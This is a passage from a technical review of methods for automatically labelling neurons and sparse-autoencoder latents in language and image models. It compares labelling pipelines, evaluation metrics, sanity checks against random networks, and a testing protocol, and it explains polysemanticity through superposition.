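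| Dallas | 0.941 | 0.784 | 0.946 | 0.610 |
| capital | 0.928 | 0.907 | 0.828 | 0.792 |
| Texas | 0.871 | 0.925 | 0.997 | 0.951 |
| location | 0.771 | 0.618 | 0.739 | 0.579 |
| say a capital | 0.797 | 0.853 | 0.727 | 0.518 |
| say a location | 0.465 | 0.545 | 0.846 | 0.656 |
| say Austin | 0.437 | 0.665 | 0.598 | 0.598 |
| Mean | 0.774 | 0.779 | 0.812 | 0.648 |

The expert and the model did equally well on inputs on average, but the expert did better on all three "say" groups, where the causes may be harder to see. The model did at least as well as the expert on outputs every time.

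The comparison favours the model in two ways. Its labels were chosen from 20 candidates using the same score the table reports, and going from 5 candidates to 20 had substantially raised its input scores. On the output side, the same model wrote the labels and simulated from them, so it may simply be good at interpreting its own phrasing. Eight groups from one circuit are too few to settle whether the model or an expert writes better labels, but they are enough to make the model's labels worth using, given the cost of an expert's time.

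#### Trying the labels on the model

The researchers then ran the whole process automatically on the questions about capitals, with 64 groups, and zeroed one group at a time. Before any group was zeroed, the model gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5% when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas.

| Group set to zero | Most likely next words |
|---|---|
| None | Austin 96.5% |
| Dallas Texas | Austin 52.7%, Oklahoma 22.1%, Atlanta 11.8% |
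| capital city first token | Texas 93.4%, Oklahoma 3.2% |
| not[southern capitals] | Austin 98.4% |

All three changes fit the labels. Removing the neurons for Dallas and Texas left the model unable to reliably identify the state in question, and removing those for capitals made it name the state instead of the city. Most other groups had little effect when removed. Some labels were less useful for prediction. Removing "not[direct capital answers]" should have made "Austin" more likely, but its probability fell slightly, to 95.3%. That group also suppresses the names of states, so removing it may have boosted "Texas" more than "Austin".

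The full descriptions look worse than the short labels. The input description for the Dallas group lists "hard drinks" and "Virginia Beach" among its examples, and the one for a group about North Carolina begins with a nonsense word. Some groups also have different short labels in different parts of the paper. Group 8 is labeled "not[factual city answers]" in one place and "not[Phoenix Arizona]" in another, and a reader would expect quite different things from a group with each label.

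Arora and colleagues repeated the analysis on a larger model, Qwen3 32B, where zeroing a group labelled "Austin Dallas capital" reduced the probability of "Austin" to 2.6%. They also traced all 10,000 additions of two numbers in their dataset and sorted the neurons into 256 groups, with labels such as "sums near 42". For 18 + 24, however, neither zeroing nor doubling any single group changed the model's top answer. Even so, the groups may well describe real parts of the calculation.

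### Labels from the words a neuron promotes

An output label does not need a whole attribution graph. OpenAI had already pointed out that labels based only on activations can leave a neuron's function unclear. A neuron that is active on full stops might be making a capital letter more likely in the next word, or it might be counting sentences, and its activations would look the same in both cases.

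Gur-Arieh and colleagues, who tested labels from both kinds of evidence, used two cheap ways of finding the words that a unit promotes. The first runs no text at all. A neuron adds a fixed pattern of numbers, v, to the model's running total, and the model's last step compares that total with a list of numbers for every word in its vocabulary. Applying the last step to v alone gives each word a score:

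$$\mathbf{w}=W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(\mathbf{v})$$

LayerNorm is the model's usual rescaling, and W_U holds every word's list of numbers. Suppose we leave out the rescaling and v is (2, −1), and the lists for "Austin", "Texas" and "Oklahoma" are (3, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2). The scores are 6, 1 and −2, so the neuron promotes "Austin" and suppresses "Oklahoma". The explainer gets the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring words and describes what they have in common.

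The second method is to raise the unit to a high value while the model reads 32 random passages, and average the change in each word's score. This takes more work, but it measures the unit's effect on the scores, including any effect that passes through later layers. The first method assumes that the neuron's pattern reaches the output unchanged, which is a poor assumption early in the network. Arora and colleagues looked for the first-layer neuron that contributed most to a word. More than half the time, it was at an earlier position than the one where the model was choosing that word, so its effect must have travelled through attention.

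Promoted words are also useful when nobody knows what activates a unit. Some latents seem dead because no passage in a large collection activates them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used labels from promoted words to guess which inputs might activate such latents, and found inputs that activated some of them.

The team combined the two kinds of evidence either by showing the explainer the activating passages and the promoted words together, or by placing two separate labels side by side. When a language model merged the two labels into one smoother description, the result was worse on every measure. ADAG's short labels are merged in a similar way, so it is safer to read them alongside the two longer labels.

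Paulo and colleagues give a further reason to look at outputs. They found a latent in Gemma 2 9B that promotes words about reputation but has no simple description of what activates it. Describing its inputs properly would require explaining how the model predicts that such a word is coming. This is likely to get harder as models improve, but the effect on the output may stay simple. In their sample, latents with poor input labels tended to have slightly better output labels, though the relationship was weak.

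### Letting a language model annotate the graph

ADAG groups neurons by their measured behaviour and then describes the groups. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) instead described every unit first and then had a language model sort the descriptions. Doing this by hand takes one or two hours per graph.

The study used the small language model Gemma-2-2B and units from transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to reproduce what an MLP block computes. (Their units are latents too.) For each latent in a graph, GPT-5 mini saw five activating passages and the words that the latent most promotes and suppresses, and wrote a description. If the effect on the output was clearer, the description could take the form "say X". GPT-5 mini then grouped the latents in three passes:

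1. It read the descriptions of the 50 most influential latents, together with the prompt and the model's three likeliest next words, and proposed named groups.
2. It went through the rest in batches of 50, adding each latent to a group, starting a new one or leaving it out.
3. It merged groups that meant the same thing, dropped irrelevant ones and moved misplaced latents.

This cost about 5 cents for a graph with 40 to 80 latents and about 60 cents for one with 585. The researchers used two tests to compare the groups with groups made by people on 15 graphs. In one, a model read a group's description and had to find the only member among 10 latents, using their descriptions. In the other, it had to pick the 5 passages out of 10 that activated a member of the group.

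| Grouping | Finding the latent | Finding the passages | Latents per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 66.6% | 81.8% | 4.9 |
| GPT-5 mini, top 50 latents | 80.8% | 81.7% | 4.0 |
| GPT-5 mini, top 100 latents | 83.1% | 82.1% | 7.1 |
| GPT-5 mini, all latents | 93.4% | 83.2% | 26.4 |
| Random groups | 22.1% | 54.7% | – |

The automatic groups' lead over the human ones in the first test means little, because GPT-5 mini sorted the latents by their descriptions and the test then measured whether latents with matching descriptions were in the same group. A person who grouped two latents because of their place in the graph would lose points for it. The lead nearly disappears in the second test, which uses real passages. So the automatic groups are about as coherent as the human ones, and they cost less than a dollar a graph instead of taking a researcher an hour or two.

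Patel and colleagues also wrote 100 questions like the one about Dallas, half with a state and half with a country as the unstated middle step. The pipeline found a group for the middle step in 97 of them. It missed existing latents in two of the others, and the last had none to find. Suppressing the group made the right answer less likely, and doubling it made the right answer more likely.

The method was less successful with arithmetic, where its labels were too coarse to reflect what researchers already knew about the calculation. It uses little besides text, and text about numbers is a poor guide to which sums activate a latent. The pipeline does not use a latent's layer, its position in the prompt or its links to other latents, all of which a person would consult.

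When annotation takes little effort, researchers can search many graphs for surprises. The team annotated 1,000 graphs for sentences from Wikipedia and had a model rate how interesting each one was. People then read the top ten and found two worth reporting. In one, the text described a highway that "begins to follow the North", and the model's next word was "Fork". Groups about rivers were active although nothing in the text mentioned water. The model's continuation mentioned a fork of the Flathead River, so it may have been preparing to write about the river. The team did not test this further.

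### Captions and experiments for image networks

The team at MIT and elsewhere found text-detecting units in an image classifier using labels from a method called MILAN. MILAN takes the pictures that most activate a unit, hides everything except the regions where the unit is active, and has a captioning network describe what remains. The network learned from descriptions people had written of such regions. Like *CLIP-Dissect*, MILAN corrects for phrases that would suit almost any unit.

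Describe-and-Dissect, a newer method, uses an ordinary captioning model instead of one trained for the purpose. The model describes the activating pictures and parts of them, and a language model finds what the captions have in common. An image generator then draws pictures of each candidate label, and the program keeps the candidate whose pictures best fit the neuron. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (Bai et al., 2025) reports that people chose the method's label as the best more than twice as often as they chose the strongest rival's. Lily Weng Lab, which developed the method, found a smaller advantage for neurons with known correct names. The method's labels were closer to those names than MILAN's by 0.18 on one measure of similarity, but by only 0.05 and 0.008 on two others. Bouanani and colleagues divided the work similarly in 2026, when they added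 machine-written phrases to their lists.

The explainer in all these methods works from evidence that somebody else selected, but MAIA, an agent from 2024, gathers its own by running experiments on the neuron, as Bau Lab's class notes *Automated Interpretability* explain. A vision-language model writes short programs that search for activating pictures, generate new ones or edit existing ones. It reads the resulting activations, then decides what to try next. If a neuron is active for a dog in a bow tie, the agent can remove the tie, then put it on a cat. This is closer to how a researcher works than captioning is, and it can rule out a wrong label that fits all the original pictures. But it takes many exchanges with a large model for each neuron. Choi and colleagues thought that too expensive for labelling an entire language model, so they generated many quick guesses and scored them with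 a small simulator.

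## Testing whether a label is right

If "pets" is the right label for a neuron, the neuron should be active on pictures of pets and inactive on everything else. To test a label, a researcher compares the neuron's activations on a set of inputs with a record of which inputs show the labeled concept. That record can come from people, an existing dataset, or a language model that is given the label but not the activations. The label's score measures how closely the activations match the record.

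Labels have to be tested on inputs that weren't used to write them, because a capable explainer can nearly always find something that ten passages have in common, even if it is a coincidence. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses one set of articles for writing labels and another for testing them, each with about 500,000 tokens. Two language models write labels, and each tests the other's, so that neither has the advantage of interpreting its own phrasing.

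### Recall, precision and overlap

Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the usual scores with six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron that detects pets is active on the first three. Recall is the share of activating pictures that show the label's concept. For the label "dog", it is 2/3 because the cat also activates the neuron. Precision is the share of pictures showing the concept that activate the neuron, and here it is 1 because both dogs do.

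Network Dissection calculates intersection over union from areas, but here it is calculated from numbers of pictures. For "dog", three pictures show a dog, activate the neuron, or do both. Two of them do both, so the score is 2/3. F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision. The last two columns are calculated from the same six pictures.

| Label | Recall | Precision | Intersection over union | F1 | Correlation |
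|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 | undefined |

Only "pet" gets 1 on every measure. Recall alone can't separate it from "animal", which is too broad, and precision alone can't separate it from "dog" or "cat", which are too narrow. The correlation for "animal" is undefined because the label fits every picture and so never varies. F1 always ranks labels in the same order as intersection over union (IoU), since F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU).

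These definitions take the neuron's activity as the truth and the label as the prediction. Some papers instead treat the neuron as a detector of the concept, which swaps precision and recall. A reader who sees "precision 0.9" therefore has to check which convention the paper uses. F1, intersection over union and correlation are the same either way.

### Two checks on the scores themselves

Oikarinen and colleagues turned the example into two tests that any scoring method should pass. Both start with a good label and the list of inputs that show its concept, then change the list in a way that should lower the score. The missing labels test deletes a random half of the list, as if the label were too narrow. The extra labels test adds random inputs until the list is twice as long, as if the label were too broad.

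Suppose a neuron is active on 10 of 10,000 inputs and the right label fits exactly those 10. The missing labels test keeps the label on only 5 of them, and the extra labels test adds it to 10 inputs it doesn't fit.

| Measure | Right label | Half missing | False ones added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Precision | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.999 |
| AUROC | 1 | 0.75 | 0.9995 |
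| Intersection over union | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| F1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Accuracy, the share of inputs on which label and neuron agree, hardly changes because the label doesn't apply and the neuron is inactive on nearly all of the 10,000 inputs. AUROC has the same weakness when the label is too broad. This sparsity is normal because most concepts are rare and latents are designed to activate rarely.

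The researchers applied both tests to 18 measures, using simulated neurons and real ones from image and language models. A measure passed if its score fell by more than 0.001 for over 90% of the neurons in every test. Five passed: ordinary (Pearson) correlation, cosine similarity, intersection over union, F1, and the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all thresholds. Replacing the random additions with real broader categories gave essentially the same results.

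They also tested the metrics on neurons whose concepts they already knew, such as those in a classifier's last layer. They scored every pairing of a neuron and a label, then checked whether the correct pairings scored highest. On a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0, correlation scored 0.88, cosine similarity 0.87, area under the precision-recall curve 0.84, F1 0.81 and recall 0.67. Correlation seems the best default. Cosine similarity did nearly as well, but it changes if a constant is added to every activation, so a neuron with a high resting level can get a misleading score.

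### Why the strongest activations are not enough

Many studies show people the inputs that activate a neuron most and ask whether the label fits them. This measures only recall, so "animal" would get a perfect score for the pet neuron. A label that describes only the strongest activations would also score well, even if the neuron responded to something else when it activated more weakly.

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, instead paid raters to mark which pictures showed a label's concept, and chose the pictures to estimate the correlation over a whole dataset. They compared five methods on 100 neurons from each of two image networks. Linear Explanations had the highest average correlation, 0.19, followed by CLIP-Dissect with 0.16. Describe-and-Dissect averaged only 0.12, although people had strongly preferred its labels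 when they saw the top pictures. MAIA, the agent that runs its own experiments, also averaged 0.12.

Even the best of these correlations is low, partly because raters make mistakes and partly because each neuron is described by only one concept. In an automated version of the test on ResNet-50, the correlation for one variant of Linear Explanations rose from 0.18 with a single concept to 0.29 with a weighted combination of about four. Still, someone who knows only the label can predict very little of what a typical neuron in these layers does.

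Bills and colleagues, who introduced the explainer and simulator, scored each label on a mixture of strongly activating passages and random ones. This is better than using top passages alone, but it distorts the correlation because activating passages are far more common in the mixture than in ordinary text. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* gives the example of a neuron labeled "years 2000 and 2001" that responds only to "2000". The test uses five top passages and five random ones, so if one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the random five will include it about 0.5% of the time. When they don't, the label can get a perfect score even though the neuron doesn't respond to half of what the label covers.

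When Oikarinen and colleagues calculated correlations from such a mixture, adding false labels lowered the score for only 60% of real neurons, compared with over 99% when they used the whole dataset. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports that scores drop considerably when only random passages are used. The latents still scored higher than the alternatives, so the mixture inflated the scores more than it changed the ranking.

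Random passages are too easy as negative examples, however. A label such as "legal text" will exclude nearly all of them, even if the neuron responds only to one clause in contracts. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* therefore adds passages that leave the latent inactive but activate another latent with a similar direction. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, ranks tests with such passages as the strongest evidence for a description, followed by correct predictions on unseen examples, with hand-picked activating examples as the weakest.

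### GPT-4's labels under a stricter test

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, by Huang, Geiger and colleagues, tested 300 of GPT-4's labels for neurons in GPT-2 XL. All 300 were among the few that had scored at least 0.8 in the original work.

In one study, researchers measured a label's precision by having GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the label and write a sentence containing each one. They checked these sentences by hand, found over 95% valid and removed the rest. To measure recall, they searched a large body of text for strings that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether each string fit the label.

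Average precision was 0.64 and average recall 0.50, with an F1 of 0.56. On average, then, 36% of the strings that fitted a label didn't activate its neuron. For instance, the neuron labeled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". Half of the strings that activated a neuron didn't fit its label. Labels paired with neurons at random had an F1 of 0, so GPT-4's labels contained some information about their neurons.

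The original scores were no guide to which of these labels were better, as their correlation with F1 was −0.1. However, all 300 labels had original scores between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range tends to weaken any correlation. The recall figure may also understate the labels' quality, because any activation above zero counted as active, whereas GPT-4 had written its labels from strong activations.

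In a second test, the researchers asked whether the model uses these neurons as their labels suggest. Given "The year after 2023 is", a model should continue with 2024. The researchers replaced a neuron's activation on this prompt with its activation on "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron represents the year, the answer should change to 2001. They used similar tasks for numbers, verb tenses and country capitals, and intervened on increasingly large groups of neurons.

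Neurons selected by GPT-4's labels had about as much effect as randomly selected ones, except that neurons with labels about numbers had somewhat more. Neurons selected because their activations tracked the relevant words had much more effect than either. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that tracked the words best accounted for 80% of the whole layer's effect. Suitable neurons evidently existed, but selecting by label missed them. No single neuron changed the model's behaviour on any task.

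Choosing which neurons to edit by searching the labels for "years" would have worked about as well as picking neurons at random. A label can still describe a neuron's inputs correctly even if the neuron doesn't matter for a particular task, since a model might detect years in one place and add one to them in another.

### Do newer labels do better?

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, tested the labels that Choi and colleagues had released for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using a sample of 1,000 neurons from one layer. They used four measures, each with a maximum of 1:

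- Clarity: a language model writes texts from the label, and these should activate the neuron more than ordinary texts do.
- Responsiveness: among ordinary texts, those that clearly show the concept should activate the neuron more than those that don't.
- Purity: the texts that activate the neuron most should show the concept and nothing else.
- Faithfulness: changing the neuron's activation should make the model write about the concept more often.

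Many of the labels had high simulation scores but low purity, meaning their neurons also responded strongly to inputs the labels didn't describe. The 10% of labels with the best simulation scores were only slightly better than average on clarity and responsiveness, and were worse than average on purity. Puri and colleagues attribute this to the training of Choi and colleagues' explainer, which learned from labels that the simulator had scored highly. If they are right, the explainer has partly learned to write labels that get high simulation scores, even when the labels are poor by other measures.

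They also compared several ways of labelling latents in the language model Gemma-2-2B. One, TF-IDF, is an old formula that picks out words frequent in some texts and rare in others, without using a language model. Another describes a latent by the words it makes the model more likely to output.

| Measure | Neuronpedia | TF-IDF | Promoted words | The researchers' own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
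| Responsiveness | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| Purity | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Faithfulness | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

Neuronpedia's labels, which a language model wrote, were hardly better overall than a list of typical words. The researchers' own labels did best on the three measures of input, but they had used FADE to improve the instructions for writing them, so this is not an independent comparison. For the model's neurons, faithfulness was only about 0.01, so changing one neuron almost never made the concept appear. (The measure can't detect a neuron that suppresses a concept.)

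*Sparse Transformer* (2026) found that neuron labels were much more accurate in a model built to keep most of its neurons inactive. GPT-4o-mini labeled 100 random neurons, then used each label to predict which of 20 new passages activated the neuron, half of which did. Its predictions were right 86.6% of the time for that model, 66.7% for an equally wide model without the restriction, and 56.5% for an ordinary language model, which is barely better than guessing.

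Even 87% accuracy overstates how well a label works on real text, because half of the test passages activated the neuron and far fewer real passages do. If the neuron is active on 1% of ordinary passages, and the label sorts both active and inactive passages correctly 87% of the time, then out of 10,000 passages it would pick out 87 of the 100 active ones and wrongly pick out 1,287 of the 9,900 inactive ones. Only 6% of the passages it picked out would activate the neuron.

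### Writing new inputs from the label

Writing new inputs can reveal a property that all the inputs in a dataset share by coincidence. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a latent that Neuronpedia's label connects with instructions for web development. Texts written to match that label didn't activate the latent at all. Texts written to match a narrower label, about the programming language Dart and particular objects in it, activated it strongly. Another latent had a label about third-person singular verbs, but it actually responded to the word "Hates" in film titles.

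A failure of this kind shows that the label is wrong or too vague, but does not always show which. Puri and colleagues describe a latent that responds to the expression "under someone's belt" and is labelled "belt". The label is close to the truth, but most people would use it to write sentences about trousers, which would not activate the latent.

A label that passes this test has been checked only on typical cases, because a language model asked for sentences about pets will probably write about dogs and cats, not tortoises. The test also can't measure recall, because it doesn't check what else activates the neuron. For comparison texts, Gur-Arieh and colleagues had a model write texts without the concept, while Puri and colleagues used ordinary text, since a model told to avoid a subject may write oddly. But some ordinary texts will contain the concept by chance, and counting them as negatives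 makes the list of positives incomplete. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest measuring precision on model-written inputs and recall on existing ones, as Huang and colleagues did.

### Editing only the concept

Changing only the concept in one input and comparing the two activations is more informative than comparing a new sentence about pets with a random sentence. Those two sentences differ in subject, style and length, and any of these might affect the neuron.

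Bouanani and colleagues describe a neuron that detects cartons but could easily get the label "cat", because cats like to sit in cartons and many of the pictures that activate it most show one doing so. Removing only the cat from such a picture should hardly affect the neuron, while removing only the carton should stop it from activating. Either result would rule out "cat", which the original pictures could not do.

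Xie and Al-Moubayed made edits of this kind to text by deleting words. They used only sentences with a single emotive word, because a second would still convey the sentiment after the first was deleted. They also added phrases, but this is a less clean edit because it also makes the sentence longer.

If a test of a label finds no effect, either the label is wrong or the test is too weak to detect anything, and you can't tell which from ordinary inputs. It therefore makes sense to run the test first on a neuron whose correct label is known, such as one in a classifier's last layer.

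The edits also need to be checked. *UNMASK* (2026) looked for superficial cues that text classifiers rely on. One language model rewrote texts to remove one cue at a time, and another kept only the rewrites that still had the same correct answer. The researchers removed duplicate rewrites of the same text, then used a paired t-test to compare the classifier's output on the original and rewritten texts. One of the ten cues had no detectable effect, but only 27 pairs were left for it, so the test could have missed a small effect.

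A paired test measures the change within each pair, which removes most of the variation between inputs. In an invented example, deleting the concept from 36 texts lowers a neuron's activation by 0.6 on average, and the changes have a standard deviation of 1.5. The standard error is 1.5 / √36 = 0.25, so the fall is 2.4 standard errors, and chance would produce a change at least this large about 2% of the time. With two separate sets of 36 texts and activations that have a standard deviation of 3, the standard error would be 0.71, so the same difference would be less than one standard error and could easily be due to chance.

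Almost any edit changes an activation a little, so the test also needs a control edit, such as deleting or replacing a different word of similar length and prominence in each text. The label is supported only if removing the concept changes the activation clearly more than the control edit does.

### High scores from untrained networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) measured the usual scores for networks that had learned nothing. They took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced their weights with random numbers. They trained sparse autoencoders on the trained and random versions, had a language model label 100 latents from each autoencoder, and tested the labels. In the main test, a language model saw passages with some words marked and judged from the label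 whether the marked words were the ones that activated the latent.

The trained version scored higher than the random version in the smallest model, but their scores overlapped in the largest. The researchers also ran the trained model after replacing each word with new random numbers every time it occurred, and the scores fell to about the level of guessing.

That control suggests why labels for a random network can score high. The network still receives the same numbers each time the word "span" appears, and different numbers for other words. Its activations therefore differ from word to word, and a latent can pick out a single word. The label "the word 'span'" is then correct and easy to test, so it scores high even though the network was never trained.

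To check this, the researchers used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activation was spread over different words. A latent that responds to only one word has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight words has 3 bits. In trained models, the entropy rose in later layers, as expected if latents there represent more abstract things. In random models, it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way.

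Critics replied that latents for single words are the easiest to label, so the similar scores are weak evidence about the more interesting latents that only trained models have. They added that Bricken and colleagues had tried random weights in a one-layer model in 2023. The latents there that didn't respond to single words made little sense, and Heap and colleagues acknowledge that automated scores did differ between the trained and random versions. Their paper concludes that a high average score can't show that the latents reflect something the model learned, and the critics' explanation supports that. Heap and colleagues don't claim that sparse autoencoders find nothing in trained models, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks.

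In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the autoencoder instead of the language model. They gave each latent a random direction and either fixed it or let it move during training while keeping a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. Labels for these latents scored 0.87, against 0.90 for a normal autoencoder. The latents that were allowed to move could still learn a good deal, because a direction within that limit can reach a similarity of 0.6 with a direction at right angles to its starting point. The language model had also already been trained, so it may have supplied much of the meaning.

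*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that automated scores rarely differ significantly between types of autoencoder. A score can be good evidence that a label fits a unit and still be nearly useless for deciding which units are worth labelling.

### How many inputs a test needs

Random samples are an inefficient way to test labels for rare concepts. If a concept appears in 50 of 50,000 pictures, a random sample of 90 has a less than 9% chance of including it, and without any examples there is nothing to measure. Oikarinen and colleagues estimate that having three people check all 50,000 pictures would cost about $600 for a single label.

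Their solution is importance sampling, which draws informative inputs more often and then weights the results to correct for this. An image model that takes little compute first estimates which pictures show the concept. The program is then more likely to draw a picture if both this estimate and the neuron's activation are unusual. Suppose it draws 45 of the 50 pictures likely to show the concept and 45 of the other 49,950. Each picture drawn from the first group then counts as about 1.1 pictures, and each from the second as 1,110. In their tests, this method matched the accuracy of random sampling with about one-thirtieth as many pictures. Without such a model, sampling by activation alone is less efficient but still much better than random sampling.

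The weights magnify mistakes, since one wrong mark in the second group counts as 1,110 wrong pictures. Paid raters were wrong about 13% of the time, so the researchers combined their answers using Bayes' rule. If a picture has a 1% chance of showing the concept and two raters say it does, the odds become (0.01 / 0.99) × (0.87 / 0.13)² = 0.45, a probability of only 31%. If the image model's initial estimate were 50%, the same two answers would raise the probability to 98%.

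Testing a label with 90 pictures and two raters per picture cost 72 cents, and the estimated correlation was off by 12% to 16% on average. The error was 12% when the calculation used both the raters' answers and the image model's estimates.

Recall and precision are easier to measure separately, because each needs only one kind of input. Recall needs inputs that activate the neuron, which are easy to find by running the network. Precision needs inputs that show the concept, which can come from a search. If precision is 0.64, testing 50 of these inputs gives a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, and testing 20 gives about 21.

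### A testing protocol

The sample sizes below are for one label, and combine the practices described above.

1. Settle what the label covers before looking at any results. More than 30% of GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 XL contain the words "related to", and nobody can say whether "pizza and related food items" includes pasta. Choose the level above which the neuron counts as active, too.
2. Set aside test inputs from documents or pictures that the explainer never saw.
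3. For recall, take about 50 inputs that activate the neuron, spread over weak and strong activations. Have people, or a model other than the explainer, judge whether each one fits the label without seeing the activations.
4. For precision, find about 50 inputs that show the concept and count how many activate the neuron. Search existing data first, and write new inputs if there are too few.
5. Add about 50 inputs that resemble the activating ones but leave the neuron inactive. If the label fits many of them, it is too broad.
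6. Report recall, precision and F1. To compare labels over a whole dataset, estimate the correlation by importance sampling, with about 90 inputs and two raters for each.
7. Score some trivial labels on the same inputs: the commonest word in the activating texts, a label borrowed from another neuron, and "anything at all". In the experiment by Dalal and colleagues, all the pictures found for "road" activated the neuron with that label, but so did 74% of the pictures found for other labels. "Any picture" would have done nearly as well.
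8. Edit the concept out of at least 30 inputs, make a control edit to each, and compare the two changes in activation. Use more pairs if the effect is likely to be small.
9. If anyone will use the label to steer or edit the model, change the neuron's activation and check that the output changes as the label implies.
10. To judge a labelling method as a whole, run it on a copy of the network with random weights and report both sets of scores.

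## Labels that fail on other inputs

A label can pass all of these tests and still be wrong about inputs that the tests left out. The test inputs may all come from one kind of text, for example, or most of them may activate the neuron strongly. Someone may also alter an input to mislead the network.

### Strong and weak activations

Suppose a neuron in an image network is active on 2,000 of 100,000 pictures. This table, with invented numbers, groups those 2,000 pictures by how strongly they activate the neuron and by what they show.

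| Activation | Pictures | Piano | Tennis court | Bread | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 10 | 50 | 48 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 to 8 | 150 | 60 | 80 | 10 | 0 |
| 4 to 6 | 400 | 40 | 240 | 100 | 20 |
| 2 to 4 | 1,400 | 50 | 300 | 350 | 700 |

The label "piano" fits this neuron's strongest activations but misses most of the others. The ten images that activate the neuron most are probably all pianos, so the label looks perfect if only those are checked. Its recall is 96% for activations above 8, but falls to 54% for those above 6, 25% for those above 4 and 10% for the whole range. Tennis courts activate the neuron three times as often as pianos do and account for more than twice as much of its total activation.

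Oikarinen and Weng labelled neurons in two ResNet image networks. Their labels fitted the 0.1% of pictures that activated each neuron most strongly, but pictures from the top 1% and 5% showed quite different things. Some of this mismatch was unavoidable, because if only 0.2% of a collection shows pianos, pianos can't fill the top 5%. Labels for colours, which are common, fitted these wider ranges better.

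In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) labelled each unit across its whole range of activations. They divided the activations into five ranges and searched for the combination of three concepts, such as "A or B but not C", that best overlapped the active regions in each. One unit in ResNet-18 responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges. The researchers inspected 128 units by hand and found that about 85% had unrelated labels somewhere in their range, whereas an earlier study of only the highest activations had found 31%. They warn that such counts are subjective.

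In the lowest activation range, 93% of the units got labels like "black or blue or grey", and units in untrained networks got the same kind of label in every range. Such a label means only that the neuron isn't responding to anything in particular. Labels from different ranges can also differ but still be related. For example, one unit responded to streets in every range, but to more specific street scenes as its activation rose.

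*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) found that a language model neuron's activations for each concept roughly form a bell curve. These curves barely overlap for some neurons, so the activation indicates the concept, but for others they coincide and no threshold can separate the concepts.

Ignoring the middle of a neuron's activation range can hide a fault in the model. In an example from *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024), a bias that the model had learned was visible in pictures from the middle of an output neuron's range but not in the pictures that activated it most. A simple precaution is to look at ten inputs from each quarter of the range instead of forty from the top.

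### Why a neuron has several meanings

The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so the concepts share neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in very small networks. One network had to compress five concepts into two numbers, then recover them through a ReLU. When the concepts often occurred together, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the concepts in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

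Suppose the two numbers are neurons, and concept 1 points along the first. The other corners of the pentagon then give these activations:

| | Concept 1 | Concept 2 | Concept 3 | Concept 4 | Concept 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Neuron 2 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.59 | −0.59 | −0.95 |

Neuron 1 is most active for concept 1, but concepts 2 and 5 also activate it about a third as strongly. Its top examples would show only concept 1, and concepts 2 and 5 would appear in its middle range, much as in the piano table.

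To recover concept 1, the network can subtract 0.31 from neuron 1 and set negative results to zero. Concept 1 alone then gives 0.69, and any other concept alone gives 0. This fails when concepts 2 and 5 occur together, because 0.62 − 0.31 = 0.31 even though concept 1 is absent. Such errors are called interference. If each concept is present 10% of the time, independently of the others, this error occurs on at most 1% of inputs.

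A layer of n neurons has only n directions that are all perpendicular to each other, but the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n, so larger layers have room for far more concepts. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), rare concepts are the most likely to share neurons, because they seldom occur together and so rarely interfere with each other.

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) suggests that superposition causes only some polysemantic neurons. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), a survey, describes a mathematical result that a network's random initial weights can produce polysemantic neurons even when neurons outnumber concepts. If so, making networks wider would not be enough to get rid of them. Elhage and colleagues also say it is very unclear how far their results apply to real networks.

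### Giving a neuron several labels

For the invented neuron, the label "piano, tennis court or bread" has a recall of 64% over the whole range, compared with 10% for "piano". Keeping only one topic per neuron, as the 2017 study of video captions did, loses this gain in recall.

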